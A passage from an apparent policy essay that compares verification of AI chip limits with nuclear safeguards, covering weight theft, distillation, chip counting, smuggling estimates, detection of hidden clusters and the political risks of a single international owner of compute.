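Weights can spread when a developer publishes them, and the developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded copies. A spy or dishonest employee may also steal them. Nuclear inspectors discover a theft because the stock no longer matches the records, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A government might keep a copy after promising to delete it. Barnett points out that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Owning all the chips in declared data centres would not give an international body a better way to check.

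These problems are why MIRI wants to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. They also weaken the case for a joint international project that would build advanced AI in one secure place. The project would need to protect its weights indefinitely from both outsiders and its own member governments, and a single theft would end its monopoly.

A stolen model does not completely replace chips, however, because each copy needs hardware to run on. Sixteen H100s can run one copy of a very large model for a limited number of users, which may be enough for a group that wants help with one attack. But a government that wanted to automate its factories or its AI research would need thousands of copies, and therefore a large data centre that inspectors could look for. This protection weakens as algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that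 better algorithms alone cut the price of running open models at a fixed level of scientific knowledge by a factor of about 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

### Distillation

A developer can copy much of a model's ability without getting its weights, by training another model on its answers. Researchers call this distillation. The larger model's answers are usually much better training material than ordinary text from the internet. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT but took only 3% as much compute to train.

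That saving leaves out the computing that somebody else already used to train the teacher model. Several estimates of algorithmic efficiency therefore count distillation as progress, although the gain comes partly from the teacher's training. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 paper for this reason and still arrived at a factor of 6, so distillation cannot explain all of the progress. Epoch AI thinks distillation helped the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months, but that Chinese developers' own methods mattered too.

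A control regime would find this copying hard to prevent because the teacher model's answers are what the company sells. A company with millions of customers cannot easily tell which of them are collecting answers to train a competing model. It can limit the number of questions per account and hide the model's reasoning, but a determined buyer can open many accounts. If governments let licensed data centres sell access to a powerful model, they should expect some of its abilities to appear in smaller models outside those centres within a few years.

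Distillation is limited because it mostly passes on what the teacher model can already do. It would help a violator match the best permitted model with less compute, but would help much less in going beyond it. An agreement that keeps every model below some level of capability therefore also limits what anyone can gain by distillation.

### The switch to centrifuges

The nuclear industry has had one comparable improvement in efficiency, the switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge used diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that let the lighter atoms through slightly more often. According to the World Nuclear Association, diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, compared with about 50 for a modern centrifuge plant. One significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium requires about 5,000 SWU, which takes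 about 12.5 million kilowatt-hours by diffusion but only 250,000 with centrifuges, about what two dozen American homes use in a year.

A diffusion plant and its power lines were easy to see in satellite images, but a centrifuge hall for a small weapons programme can fit in an ordinary industrial building or underground. Governments had to adapt, for example by controlling exports of centrifuge parts and looking for stray particles of enriched uranium.

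They also had plenty of time. France and the United States closed their last diffusion plants in 2012 and 2013, almost seventy years after Oak Ridge opened. A 50-fold saving over that period comes to about 6% a year. AI training would achieve the same saving in three and a half years if the compute it needs fell by a factor of 3 each year, and in less than a year and a half if it fell by a factor of 16. Although centrifuges cut the electricity and space needed for enrichment, a bomb still needed the same amount of enriched uranium. The IAEA could keep the same significant quantity and look for the same material in smaller buildings, whereas better algorithms reduce the amount of compute that would count as a significant quantity.

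Theft also helped centrifuges spread. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even with the designs, Pakistan had to buy special steel and electronics abroad, build thousands of machines and learn to run them. This took most of a decade and involved purchases that intelligence agencies could trace. Someone who steals training methods for an AI model likewise still needs chips and skilled staff, but someone who steals the weights of a trained model avoids nearly all of that work.

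### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares the falling cost of a given AI capability to a hypothetical in which advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium and enrichment needed for a small bomb. At first, governments could control the large stocks and the advanced plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

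Toner was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks such measures can work for what she calls frontier targets, such as limiting how many organisations can build the largest clusters, but cannot work indefinitely for a fixed capability, such as helping an amateur to make a virus. She observes that a good gaming computer can often do a task only a couple of years after it needed a world-class cluster.

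Toner calls that gap an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power companies secure their networks, require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, and stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited controls that lengthen the buffer, including delays before developers release the weights of new models. On this view, the crossing time for a capability that depends on training is roughly the length of the buffer, although a leak of the weights could end the buffer at once.

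Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may remain much cheaper than any defence, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ready first. A society can patch its software in months, but it may need years to improve the ventilation of its public buildings or build vaccine factories. If the number of chips needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would fit into a cluster of 16 in about eight years, which is long enough for a serious programme of that kind. At a factor of 16, it would take little more than three years, and many governments need that long to approve and build a single large project.

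Toner concedes that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, and she limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control, because people have no experience living with machines more capable than themselves. A delay helps with that danger only if researchers use it to learn how to build such systems safely, which MIRI's researchers think could take decades.

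## Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Any time gained by limiting chips depends on governments knowing where the chips are. Inspectors have to check that a declared site still holds everything on its list, which is easier for chips than for plutonium. They also have to find undeclared sites. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips is much easier to find than a secret centrifuge plant, but a cluster of 16 chips is not.

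### The error in a plutonium count

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, but a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid, and from then on they have to measure it. They weigh tanks, analyse samples and estimate how much plutonium has stuck to the pipes. At the end of each period, accountants work out the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

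If every measurement were perfect, MUF would be zero unless somebody had removed plutonium. In practice it is almost never zero.

Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% in the plutonium accounts at this kind of plant, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one honest year out of 20, they must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg, which is 1.65 standard errors. A thief would then have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting the theft from the accounts alone.

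Monthly accounts help because a 1% error in measuring a month's throughput is less than 7 kg, but the error in measuring what remains inside the plant does not shrink in the same way. The IAEA also uses cameras, seals and its own instruments, so a thief would have to get past those as well as the accounts. Even so, in 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that a much smaller plant, at Tokai, was short 206 kg of plutonium, roughly 3% of what it had separated over about 25 years. They later attributed most of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and poor early estimates.

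Radiation makes up for some of the uncertainty in counting nuclear material. Plutonium can set off detectors at a border, although highly enriched uranium emits much less radiation and is easier to miss. Swabs can also reveal material that a plant's owner never declared. Chips leave no such traces, so a room that held 1,000 of them last month may now contain only empty racks and unusually heavy wiring.

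### Counting chips one by one

A chip is a separate item with a serial number, so a count has no measurement error. A data centre has 100,000 chips or it has 99,984. The IAEA already handles sealed fuel assemblies and uranium cylinders this way, and it doesn't check all of them. If *d* items out of *N* are missing, the number an inspector must check at random to have a 95% chance of noticing is approximately

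*n* = *N* (1 − 0.05<sup>1/*d*</sup>).

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors could detect the loss of 1,000 by sampling 300. They would need to sample about 2,950 to detect the loss of 100, and about 17,100 to detect the loss of 16, the limit in MIRI's draft. Checking a sixth of the chips by hand would be tedious, but a program could request a signed identity from each chip over the network, provided the inspectors trusted the keys.

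Broken chips complicate the count, much as plutonium in waste complicates the accounts at Tokai. If 5% of the chips failed each year, 5,000 would leave this data centre as scrap, and an inspector who did not see them destroyed could not be sure they were broken. The supervised-scrapping rule in MIRI's draft is therefore as important to the count as the serial numbers.

The larger difficulty is making the first list of existing chips. Governments have no complete register and would have to start from the sales records of manufacturers and distributors. An international purchase would help, because the buyer would need a list of what it was paying for, and owners offered a fair price would have a reason to report their chips. But anyone who wanted the chips for a forbidden purpose would not come forward.

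### What a cluster's size gives away

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to look for data centres without the host country's permission. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect heat. Customs records can show a surge in chip imports that the declared sites don't explain, and banks can flag large purchases. Employees may report a secret site, particularly if the law protects and pays them. Electricity use can give a rough estimate of the computing done, though Wasil and colleagues caution that this may reveal only large violations.

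The table lists the estimates in MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It alongside the power each cluster would draw. The power figures are based on about 1.57 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the ratio at a large site that Epoch AI lists.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | American homes using as much | MIRI's view of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 157 MW | 130,000 | Easy, from its buildings, power use and press reports |
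| 10,000 | 16 MW | 13,000 | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 1,300 | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 160 kW | Under 130 | May be quite difficult |

A centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium a year needs about 250,000 kilowatt-hours, an average of 29 kilowatts. About 18 H100s draw that much. A state hiding 100,000 chips would have to conceal more than 5,000 times the power consumption of a small bomb programme. Power use therefore gives chip inspectors an advantage over nuclear inspectors, but that advantage disappears at the bottom of the table.

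MIRI thinks governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks. Its methods for finding smaller ones, such as checking sales records and interviewing technicians, depend on a government that wants to find the chips. MIRI concedes these methods may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the search, and MIRI's draft adds intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

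Public information alone would not be enough either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a census by Pilz and colleagues, covered more than 500 systems but only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Intelligence agencies would do better, and so would inspectors with access to Nvidia's customer records, but nobody has published a test of how much better.

Nuclear inspectors have also had their worst failures with undeclared sites. Until the 1990s, the IAEA focused on declared facilities and, according to Baker, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave the agency wider powers, including easier access to suspicious sites. As of 2023, Baker knew of no major failure in countries that accept the stronger rules, although the system had faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. The IAEA gets many of its leads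 from national intelligence agencies, and a chip inspectorate would probably need such leads even more, because it could not use swabs.

### The chips that Plan A would miss

Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the untraced 1.5% would be about 300,000. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day and could match the training compute of Grok 4 in 48 days. They would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over two hours.

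If the stock kept growing at the latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The table divides the 2025 total by country, using Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

| Untracked chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
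| 1.5% of China's stock, end of 2025 | 30,000 | 3 months | 16 months |
| 1.5% of the US stock, end of 2025 | 216,000 | 13 days | 67 days |
| 1.5% of the world stock, end of 2025 | 300,000 | 10 days | 48 days |
| 1.5% of the projected world stock, end of 2026 | 780,000 | 4 days | 19 days |

A real hidden project would take longer, because these times assume that all the chips work together in one place. A single site with 300,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 470 megawatts, and satellites would detect it. Split into groups of 1,000, the chips would occupy 300 sites, and training across those sites would waste much of their capacity. But breaking MIRI's ceiling would take no more than a few of those groups.

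The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips will stay hidden. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the group estimates a covert project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. This is mainly because compute drives much of AI progress, and a covert project would have very little of it. In one branch of the group's scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million.

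A decade is consistent with the table, since matching a model from 2025 falls far short of automating AI research. But the estimate depends on how much the covert project learns from everyone else's published methods. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

### Smuggling under US export controls

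The best practical test of chip tracking so far is the American attempt, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock, twice the share Plan A expects to lose, and about a third of the AI compute in China.

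Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips alleged in indictments and news reports to have left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted the weaker allegations and allowed for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to handle, which gave 700,000.

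Both methods involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, with a plausible range of 10 to 80%. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced this figure. Averaging the two estimates also narrows the final range, perhaps more than the evidence justifies, because both may include some of the same chips. Still, an earlier estimate by ChinaTalk, an online publication, was 452,000, well inside Epoch AI's range.

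Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged diversions.

| Case | Chips | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | About 80,000, worth $2.5 billion | US indictment, 2026 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | About 50,000 | Press investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | US criminal charges, 2025 |
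| Janford Realtor | 400 | US criminal charges, 2025 |

Most of these allegations remain unproven. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the total did. The Hao Global figure is better supported, but it is only about a fiftieth as large.

The Megaspeed figure is the chip equivalent of what nuclear inspectors call "material unaccounted for". According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, may have an innocent explanation, such as chips in transit or in storage. Nuclear inspectors would have a treaty right to ask for an explanation and return to check it, whereas American officials need the host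 government's consent to inspect a warehouse abroad.

A joint agreement would not necessarily lose this many chips to smuggling. Reselling controlled chips is legal in China, so smugglers now need to hide from only one of the two governments. Under MIRI's draft or Plan A, Beijing would have to declare the smuggled chips as well as its other chips. But American inspectors would have trouble checking that declaration, because the sales records for the smuggled chips list the wrong country. If China left all 660,000 off its list, in about three weeks those chips could do as much computation as was used to train Grok 4.

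Smuggling is only one of the gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, found that Chinese companies also buy advanced chips lawfully and use others through foreign cloud services. American rules generally allow such rentals. A register of each chip's location would therefore also need to record who is using it.

### Licensed sales and location checks

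In January 2026, the US Commerce Department relaxed its rules on selling China chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The department had presumed it would refuse licences for these sales, and it now judges each application separately. The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 on the department's performance scale (an H200 scores about 15,800) and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must certify that American buyers will not go short. For each product, the total performance of the chips they send to China may be at most half that of the chips they sell in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.

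According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the department also asks exporters in its guidance to confirm where the money comes from, who ultimately owns the customer, and that the customer was in business before October 2022, which should exclude shell companies.

Beijing turned out to be as much of an obstacle to H200 sales in China as Washington. According to IFP, an American research institute, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Chinese import approvals. In mid-March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the approvals had come and production would restart. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) argue that the sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but have not weakened China's drive to make its own chips.

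Licensed sales would help a future inspectorate because each licensed H200 has a named buyer and a laboratory record, which smuggled H200s lack. A total ban gives the United States less information about the chips that get through.

Location verification could replace some of the missing records. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds came from no more than 1,000 km away. Several servers can narrow the area. This is usually enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not to identify the building it is in. A chip that stops answering may have broken down or moved, so someone still has to visit.

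The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location verification in controlled chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends location verification partly because chips are scarce and smuggling leaves fewer for American and allied buyers. Nvidia has developed optional software of this kind, but owners who intend to move their chips are unlikely to install it. MIRI thinks that once security features are developed, engineers could add them to existing chips in one to two years, but only if governments are already tracking those chips, which excludes the hidden chips that inspectors most want to find.

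### The number of inspections

In recent years the IAEA has made roughly 3,000 inspections and other visits a year to about 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its verification budget of €171.4 million works out to about €57,000 per visit, including the cost of laboratories and equipment.

The inspection workload for chips would depend mostly on how far governments had consolidated them. Epoch AI's reference estimate is that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. They would fill 160 sites of 100,000 each, or 1,600 sites of 10,000 each, which is not many more sites than the IAEA already covers. But if only 1% of that capacity were in clusters of 100, it would add another 1,600 sites and could double the work.

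Baker roughly estimated the direct costs of inspections (inspectors' budgets and interruptions to data centres) and concluded that they would be lower than or similar to those states already accept for nuclear inspections. His estimate was for large-scale AI development in data centres, so it does not apply to a limit of 16 chips. Even with that limit, money is unlikely to be the main constraint. Ten times the IAEA's verification budget would be about €1.7 billion a year, around 0.3% of what the world's stock of chips would cost at 2025 prices. Finding enough inspectors whom both the US and China trusted would be harder than funding them.

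### States outside the agreement

An inspectorate has no right to enter a country that has not joined. MIRI admits in a post that a single reckless project in such a country could make everyone else's restraint worthless. Countries outside the agreement could also attract researchers who wanted to escape the rules, or host secret work for a member. Their companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, giving those competitors a reason to lobby against the agreement.

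MIRI would offer these states access to the members' data centres for approved uses, and technical help for poorer countries. Those that still refused would be banned from selling AI services to members and would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If any state, member or not, moved towards superintelligence, the response would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping the others neutralise its clusters.

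Denying chips to outsiders is the most convincing part of the plan, because a country cut off from both American and Chinese suppliers could not replace its ageing chips for many years. North Korea, by contrast, could mine its own uranium. Epoch AI's figures imply that 18% of the compute sold since 2022, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, went to countries other than the United States and China. American companies own some of those chips, but the countries where they are located could seize them. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a large stock of chips join.

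The nuclear precedents are less encouraging than MIRI suggests. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can respond to states that pursue forbidden technology. Sanctions badly damaged North Korea's economy, but the country still built nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can survive such a failure because one more small arsenal would not wipe out humanity. MIRI believes one superintelligence could, so an agreement that worked only as well as the treaty would fail by MIRI's own standard.

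Plan A pays less attention to other countries, which would join as observers with little say and receive a share of the benefits. Alexander considers even this optional because he thinks no other country can do much with AI. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines, and would bargain hard over security guarantees and exemptions. He is right, because those countries hold most of the power to deny chips to outsiders.

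### The will to comply

Friedman objects more broadly that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give the state a reason to comply. He does not dispute that large data centres are easier to observe than software. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would attract China, such as access to American methods and time to catch up. He also points out that Plan A's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

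The 2015 Iran nuclear deal supports his view. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but the United States left in May 2018, so better instruments would have made no difference.

Verification can still make governments more willing to comply. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing may cheat because it expects the rival to cheat first. Baker argues that weak verification increases this temptation, and Wasil and colleagues argue that states are much more likely to agree to rules they can check. Good inspection removes that fear, but it does not make a government that simply wants to win more willing to comply.

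Alexander instead proposes planning for the agreement to end. He notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian missiles for decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the Iran deal barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work on AI safety within a decade or two. That is a sensible response to a 48% risk of failure, but it helps only if the research succeeds on schedule.

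Baker expected in 2023 that states would accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they saw AI as a lower priority. He advised building a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments could expand quickly if they became more alarmed. The IAEA grew in this way, beginning with research reactors and gaining its strongest powers only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Friedman recommends a similar approach, with notifications, limited inspections of declared civilian clusters and concessions that either side can reverse. Both would start with the large data centres, where chip counts are most reliable and governments have the least to lose by admitting inspectors.

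## The power an international owner of compute would hold

An international body that owned the world's AI chips could decide which AI work went ahead, whereas an inspectorate that visited every large data centre could learn a great deal about the work but not direct it. Lilienthal's board faced a milder version of this problem in 1946. Its report, which Atomic Archive reproduces, urged negotiators to give the Authority no more activities than security required, because centralisation might make "the price of security seem too high". The board thought it could leave much of the useful work in national and private hands. An owner of AI chips would control the useful work along with the dangerous work, because both run on the same chips.

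### How ownership turns into power

The case that chips are more dangerous to own than fissile material runs as follows:

1. Chips in use produce research, software and tools for breaking into computers. Plutonium in a vault produces nothing.
2. The owner has to run its chips, because idle ones become obsolete within a few years.
3. Whoever runs the chips must decide who gets to use them.
4. Enforcing limits on that use means watching the users.
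5. The owner can use what the chips produce to protect its own position.

AI chips are productive when they run. Suppose an international body owned the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, and used them only to run a model with a trillion weights, at 10% of their peak speed. The chips would generate about 86 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 8,000 words for every person alive.

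Plutonium gives its owner one great power, the threat of making bombs from it, but that threat works mainly against foreigners. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, contrasts this with superintelligence in a July 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He argues that nobody seriously fears an American president will become dictator by threatening to bomb American cities, whereas superintelligence would be effective at everything, including internal political struggles.

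The 1946 Authority would also have produced something useful, electricity from its plutonium reactors. The board suggested handing the electricity to the host country at the "bus bar", the point where it leaves the power station, and letting that country decide who used it. An owner of chips could similarly give each member state a block of computing time. But it would then not know whether a government was using its block for hospitals or for a forbidden training run, so it would have to monitor what governments did with their computing time. A ban on particular purposes would require closer monitoring than a limit on total operations.

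Entrenchment is the most speculative step, because it depends on AI systems that can replace many people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their taxpayers. If AI systems running on an international owner's chips did the work of an army and a civil service, the owner would depend on hardly anyone, and it could have those systems design successors with the same loyalties. If AI stopped improving well short of that, the owner would resemble a very powerful electricity company, which legislatures know how to regulate.

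### Schneider-Joseph's argument

In the Substack post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David Schneider-Joseph argues that slowing AI progress may carry a catastrophic risk of its own, depending on how governments bring the slowdown about. He objects to a choice he often sees people offer between the present pace, with a very large risk of existential catastrophe, and a slowdown that greatly reduces that risk and whose only downside is a delay that is trivial on a cosmic scale.

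Some proposals would control the world's compute in ways that he thinks everyone would call draconian in any other context. Whoever ran such a system would be powerful because the controls would be severe and compute is so important. That creates a substantial risk of a permanent authoritarian society, especially while many democracies are weakening and politicians are more likely to get away with abusing the system. He adds that such a society could be worse than having no future at all, because it could include vast suffering.

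He then responds to the objection that governments already control uranium without becoming tyrannies. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but uranium is only an input to it, so inspectors can monitor uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so controlling access to them as tightly as some people propose would intrude on the privacy and freedom of everyone who uses them.

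A device that picked out only the excessively dangerous uses would answer this objection. Yonadav Shavit had hoped to find one. Schneider-Joseph says he spent many months looking and concluded that there was probably none. He knows of no meaningful precedent in the history of computing. In his guest post *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*, he describes himself as a former SpaceX and Google engineer who now works in AI safety, and in the Substack essay he says he also played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls.

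He thinks some export controls are justified, as are rules that make sellers identify their customers. But he argues that controls become more dangerous as they become more severe, and that people who are certain of doom tend to leave this danger out when they compare the risks. He thinks draconian controls probably create much greater risks than they would prevent.

The contrast between uranium and chips is sound, and the bus bar in the 1946 plan illustrates it well. Schneider-Joseph's comparison of risks is less developed. He puts no number on either risk and does not assess the proposals individually, though they differ greatly in what inspectors would need to see. His argument is strongest against rules about what chips may be used for and against limits low enough to cover ordinary users, and weaker against a high limit on training that applies only to the largest data centres, where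 inspectors would deal with a few dozen companies.

### Chip rules as ordinary regulation

In a July 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers people who called Plan A a "global panopticon" and lists what the plan requires. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them would register with the government and submit to inspections. Owners of chips would need permission to resell them. Data centres that trained AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt them.

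Alexander compares this with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies must protect their stock against theft. Doctors and patients face paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs about $14, and people don't generally think the rules have ended American liberty. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying its regulations are. Chips might cost a few percent more, but the price of a given amount of computing already falls about 30% a year.

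He also argues that critics accept far more intrusive systems without complaint. Banks monitor ordinary payments. In January 2026 the Trump administration required AI chip sellers to investigate their customers, and few people noticed. After a mass shooting in Canada in February, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen of its employees had earlier debated whether to report the killer's ChatGPT conversations to the police. Plan A, by contrast, calls for consumer AI services to keep no record of conversations.

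One weakness in the comparison with medicines is that American pharmacies also enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can search. Schneider-Joseph says chips would need this kind of monitoring and uranium does not. Most people tolerate the drug database because it covers a few drugs, but a similar database for AI would cover much of what people write, design and ask about.

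Alexander concedes that a ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, would be "a genuine cost to freedom". From 2030, the United States and China would stop large companies from training such models, though nobody would search computers for existing ones. Users would have to rely on a company's servers, and a government could put pressure on that company. Still, he doubts that much would be lost, since the latest open models cost over $100 million to train and companies may not give away a model that costs $10 billion.

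His defence applies to a plan in which companies keep their chips and compete for customers, so it does little to justify a single international owner. A pharmacist who dislikes one drug wholesaler can try another, but a hospital that lost its computing time under a world monopoly would have no other supplier.

### The concentration that already exists

Another reply to Schneider-Joseph is that compute is already concentrated in a few companies and two states, so refusing to control it will not keep power dispersed. Alexander thinks that if nobody intervenes and AI does not itself take over, one company could win the AI race as Google won search, but capture most of the income that now goes to workers. He expects that its government would then merge with it, seize it or lose power to it. Supporters of the proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources likewise argue that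 power will concentrate anyway unless states cooperate closely, and that their organisation would at least make that power accountable.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 suggest that AI compute is much more concentrated by country than by company. A standard measure of market concentration adds up the squares of each owner's percentage share, so an international owner of all AI compute would score 10,000, the score of a monopoly. Ownership by company probably scores between 1,200 and 1,700, depending on how Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle divide their combined 46%. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Counted by the country that received the chips, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China, the score is about 5,300.

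The index was designed for judging mergers and doesn't measure who commands an army. But it suggests that the companies still check one another to some extent, while the US government already has something close to a controlling position. The government showed this in June 2026 without owning any of the chips, when its letter took Anthropic's Claude Fable model offline within a day, as ChinaTalk recounts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government was worried about hacking and terrorism, and allowed the model back after Anthropic promised extra safeguards.

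A shared owner might therefore be better for governments outside the United States than depending on Washington, but it would probably be worse for users who can now choose among several companies.

Countries could also enforce the agreed limits without a world controller. Each would enforce them at home and threaten only countries that broke them, much as states do under the nuclear treaties. This would remove the danger of a single global tyrant, but it would give every participating government the means to watch and limit its own citizens' computing. A government with bad intentions would value those means whatever the treaty's purpose.

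### One international project or several

The dispute over whether compute should have a single owner overlaps with an older one over whether there should be a single AI project. Lilienthal's board considered national competition for uranium dangerous in itself, warning in a passage available on Atomic Archive that rivalry over the few rich ores could easily cause intolerable tension between states. Supporters of the compute organisation see the same danger in competition for chips. They argue that if one body developed the most advanced AI, no state would have to cut corners on safety or hand decisions to machines for fear of falling behind. Guards would also have only one or a few sites to protect.

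The proposal would limit the organisation in several ways. It could use advanced AI only for purposes such as safety research and defence against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Its structure would follow the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which had a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss. States would regain control of some computing as the situation stabilised. But the organisation would also monitor every interaction between its AI systems and the outside world, which is close to what Schneider-Joseph fears.

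Kokotajlo opposes any AI monopoly. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he says it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control a few armies of AI geniuses. Plan A would have no single global regulator. Ideally, by 2035 it would have produced about ten companies in three to six countries, and each company would have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. MIRI opposes even a well-governed joint project, because it thinks nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

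The disagreement is largely about how one large risk compares with many small ones. Suppose each of ten independent projects had a 2% chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one would lose control is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. A single project with the same 2% chance would reduce that risk by about 16 percentage points, so it would be safer overall unless the chance that someone captured it and used it to rule was greater than 16%.

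Nobody can measure these figures, and they would not be independent of one another. Competition might push the figure for each of the ten projects above 2%, and a single project might be less safe than one of several competing projects because outsiders would be slower to find its mistakes. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, so he is not claiming that several projects would be safe.

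The 1946 board left the question of who would oversee the Authority mostly to later negotiators. It suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could supervise the Authority much as committees of Congress supervise American agencies, and it wanted the staff to come from many countries. Security Council supervision would be a weak safeguard for an owner of compute, because a permanent member that had captured the owner could veto the Council's attempts to restrain it.

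### Seizure by a host state

An international owner has to put its property in some country, and that country's soldiers could seize it. Lilienthal's board did not expect the Authority to defend its plants. It thought a UN guard might be desirable but could be little more than a token, and it relied on three other things.

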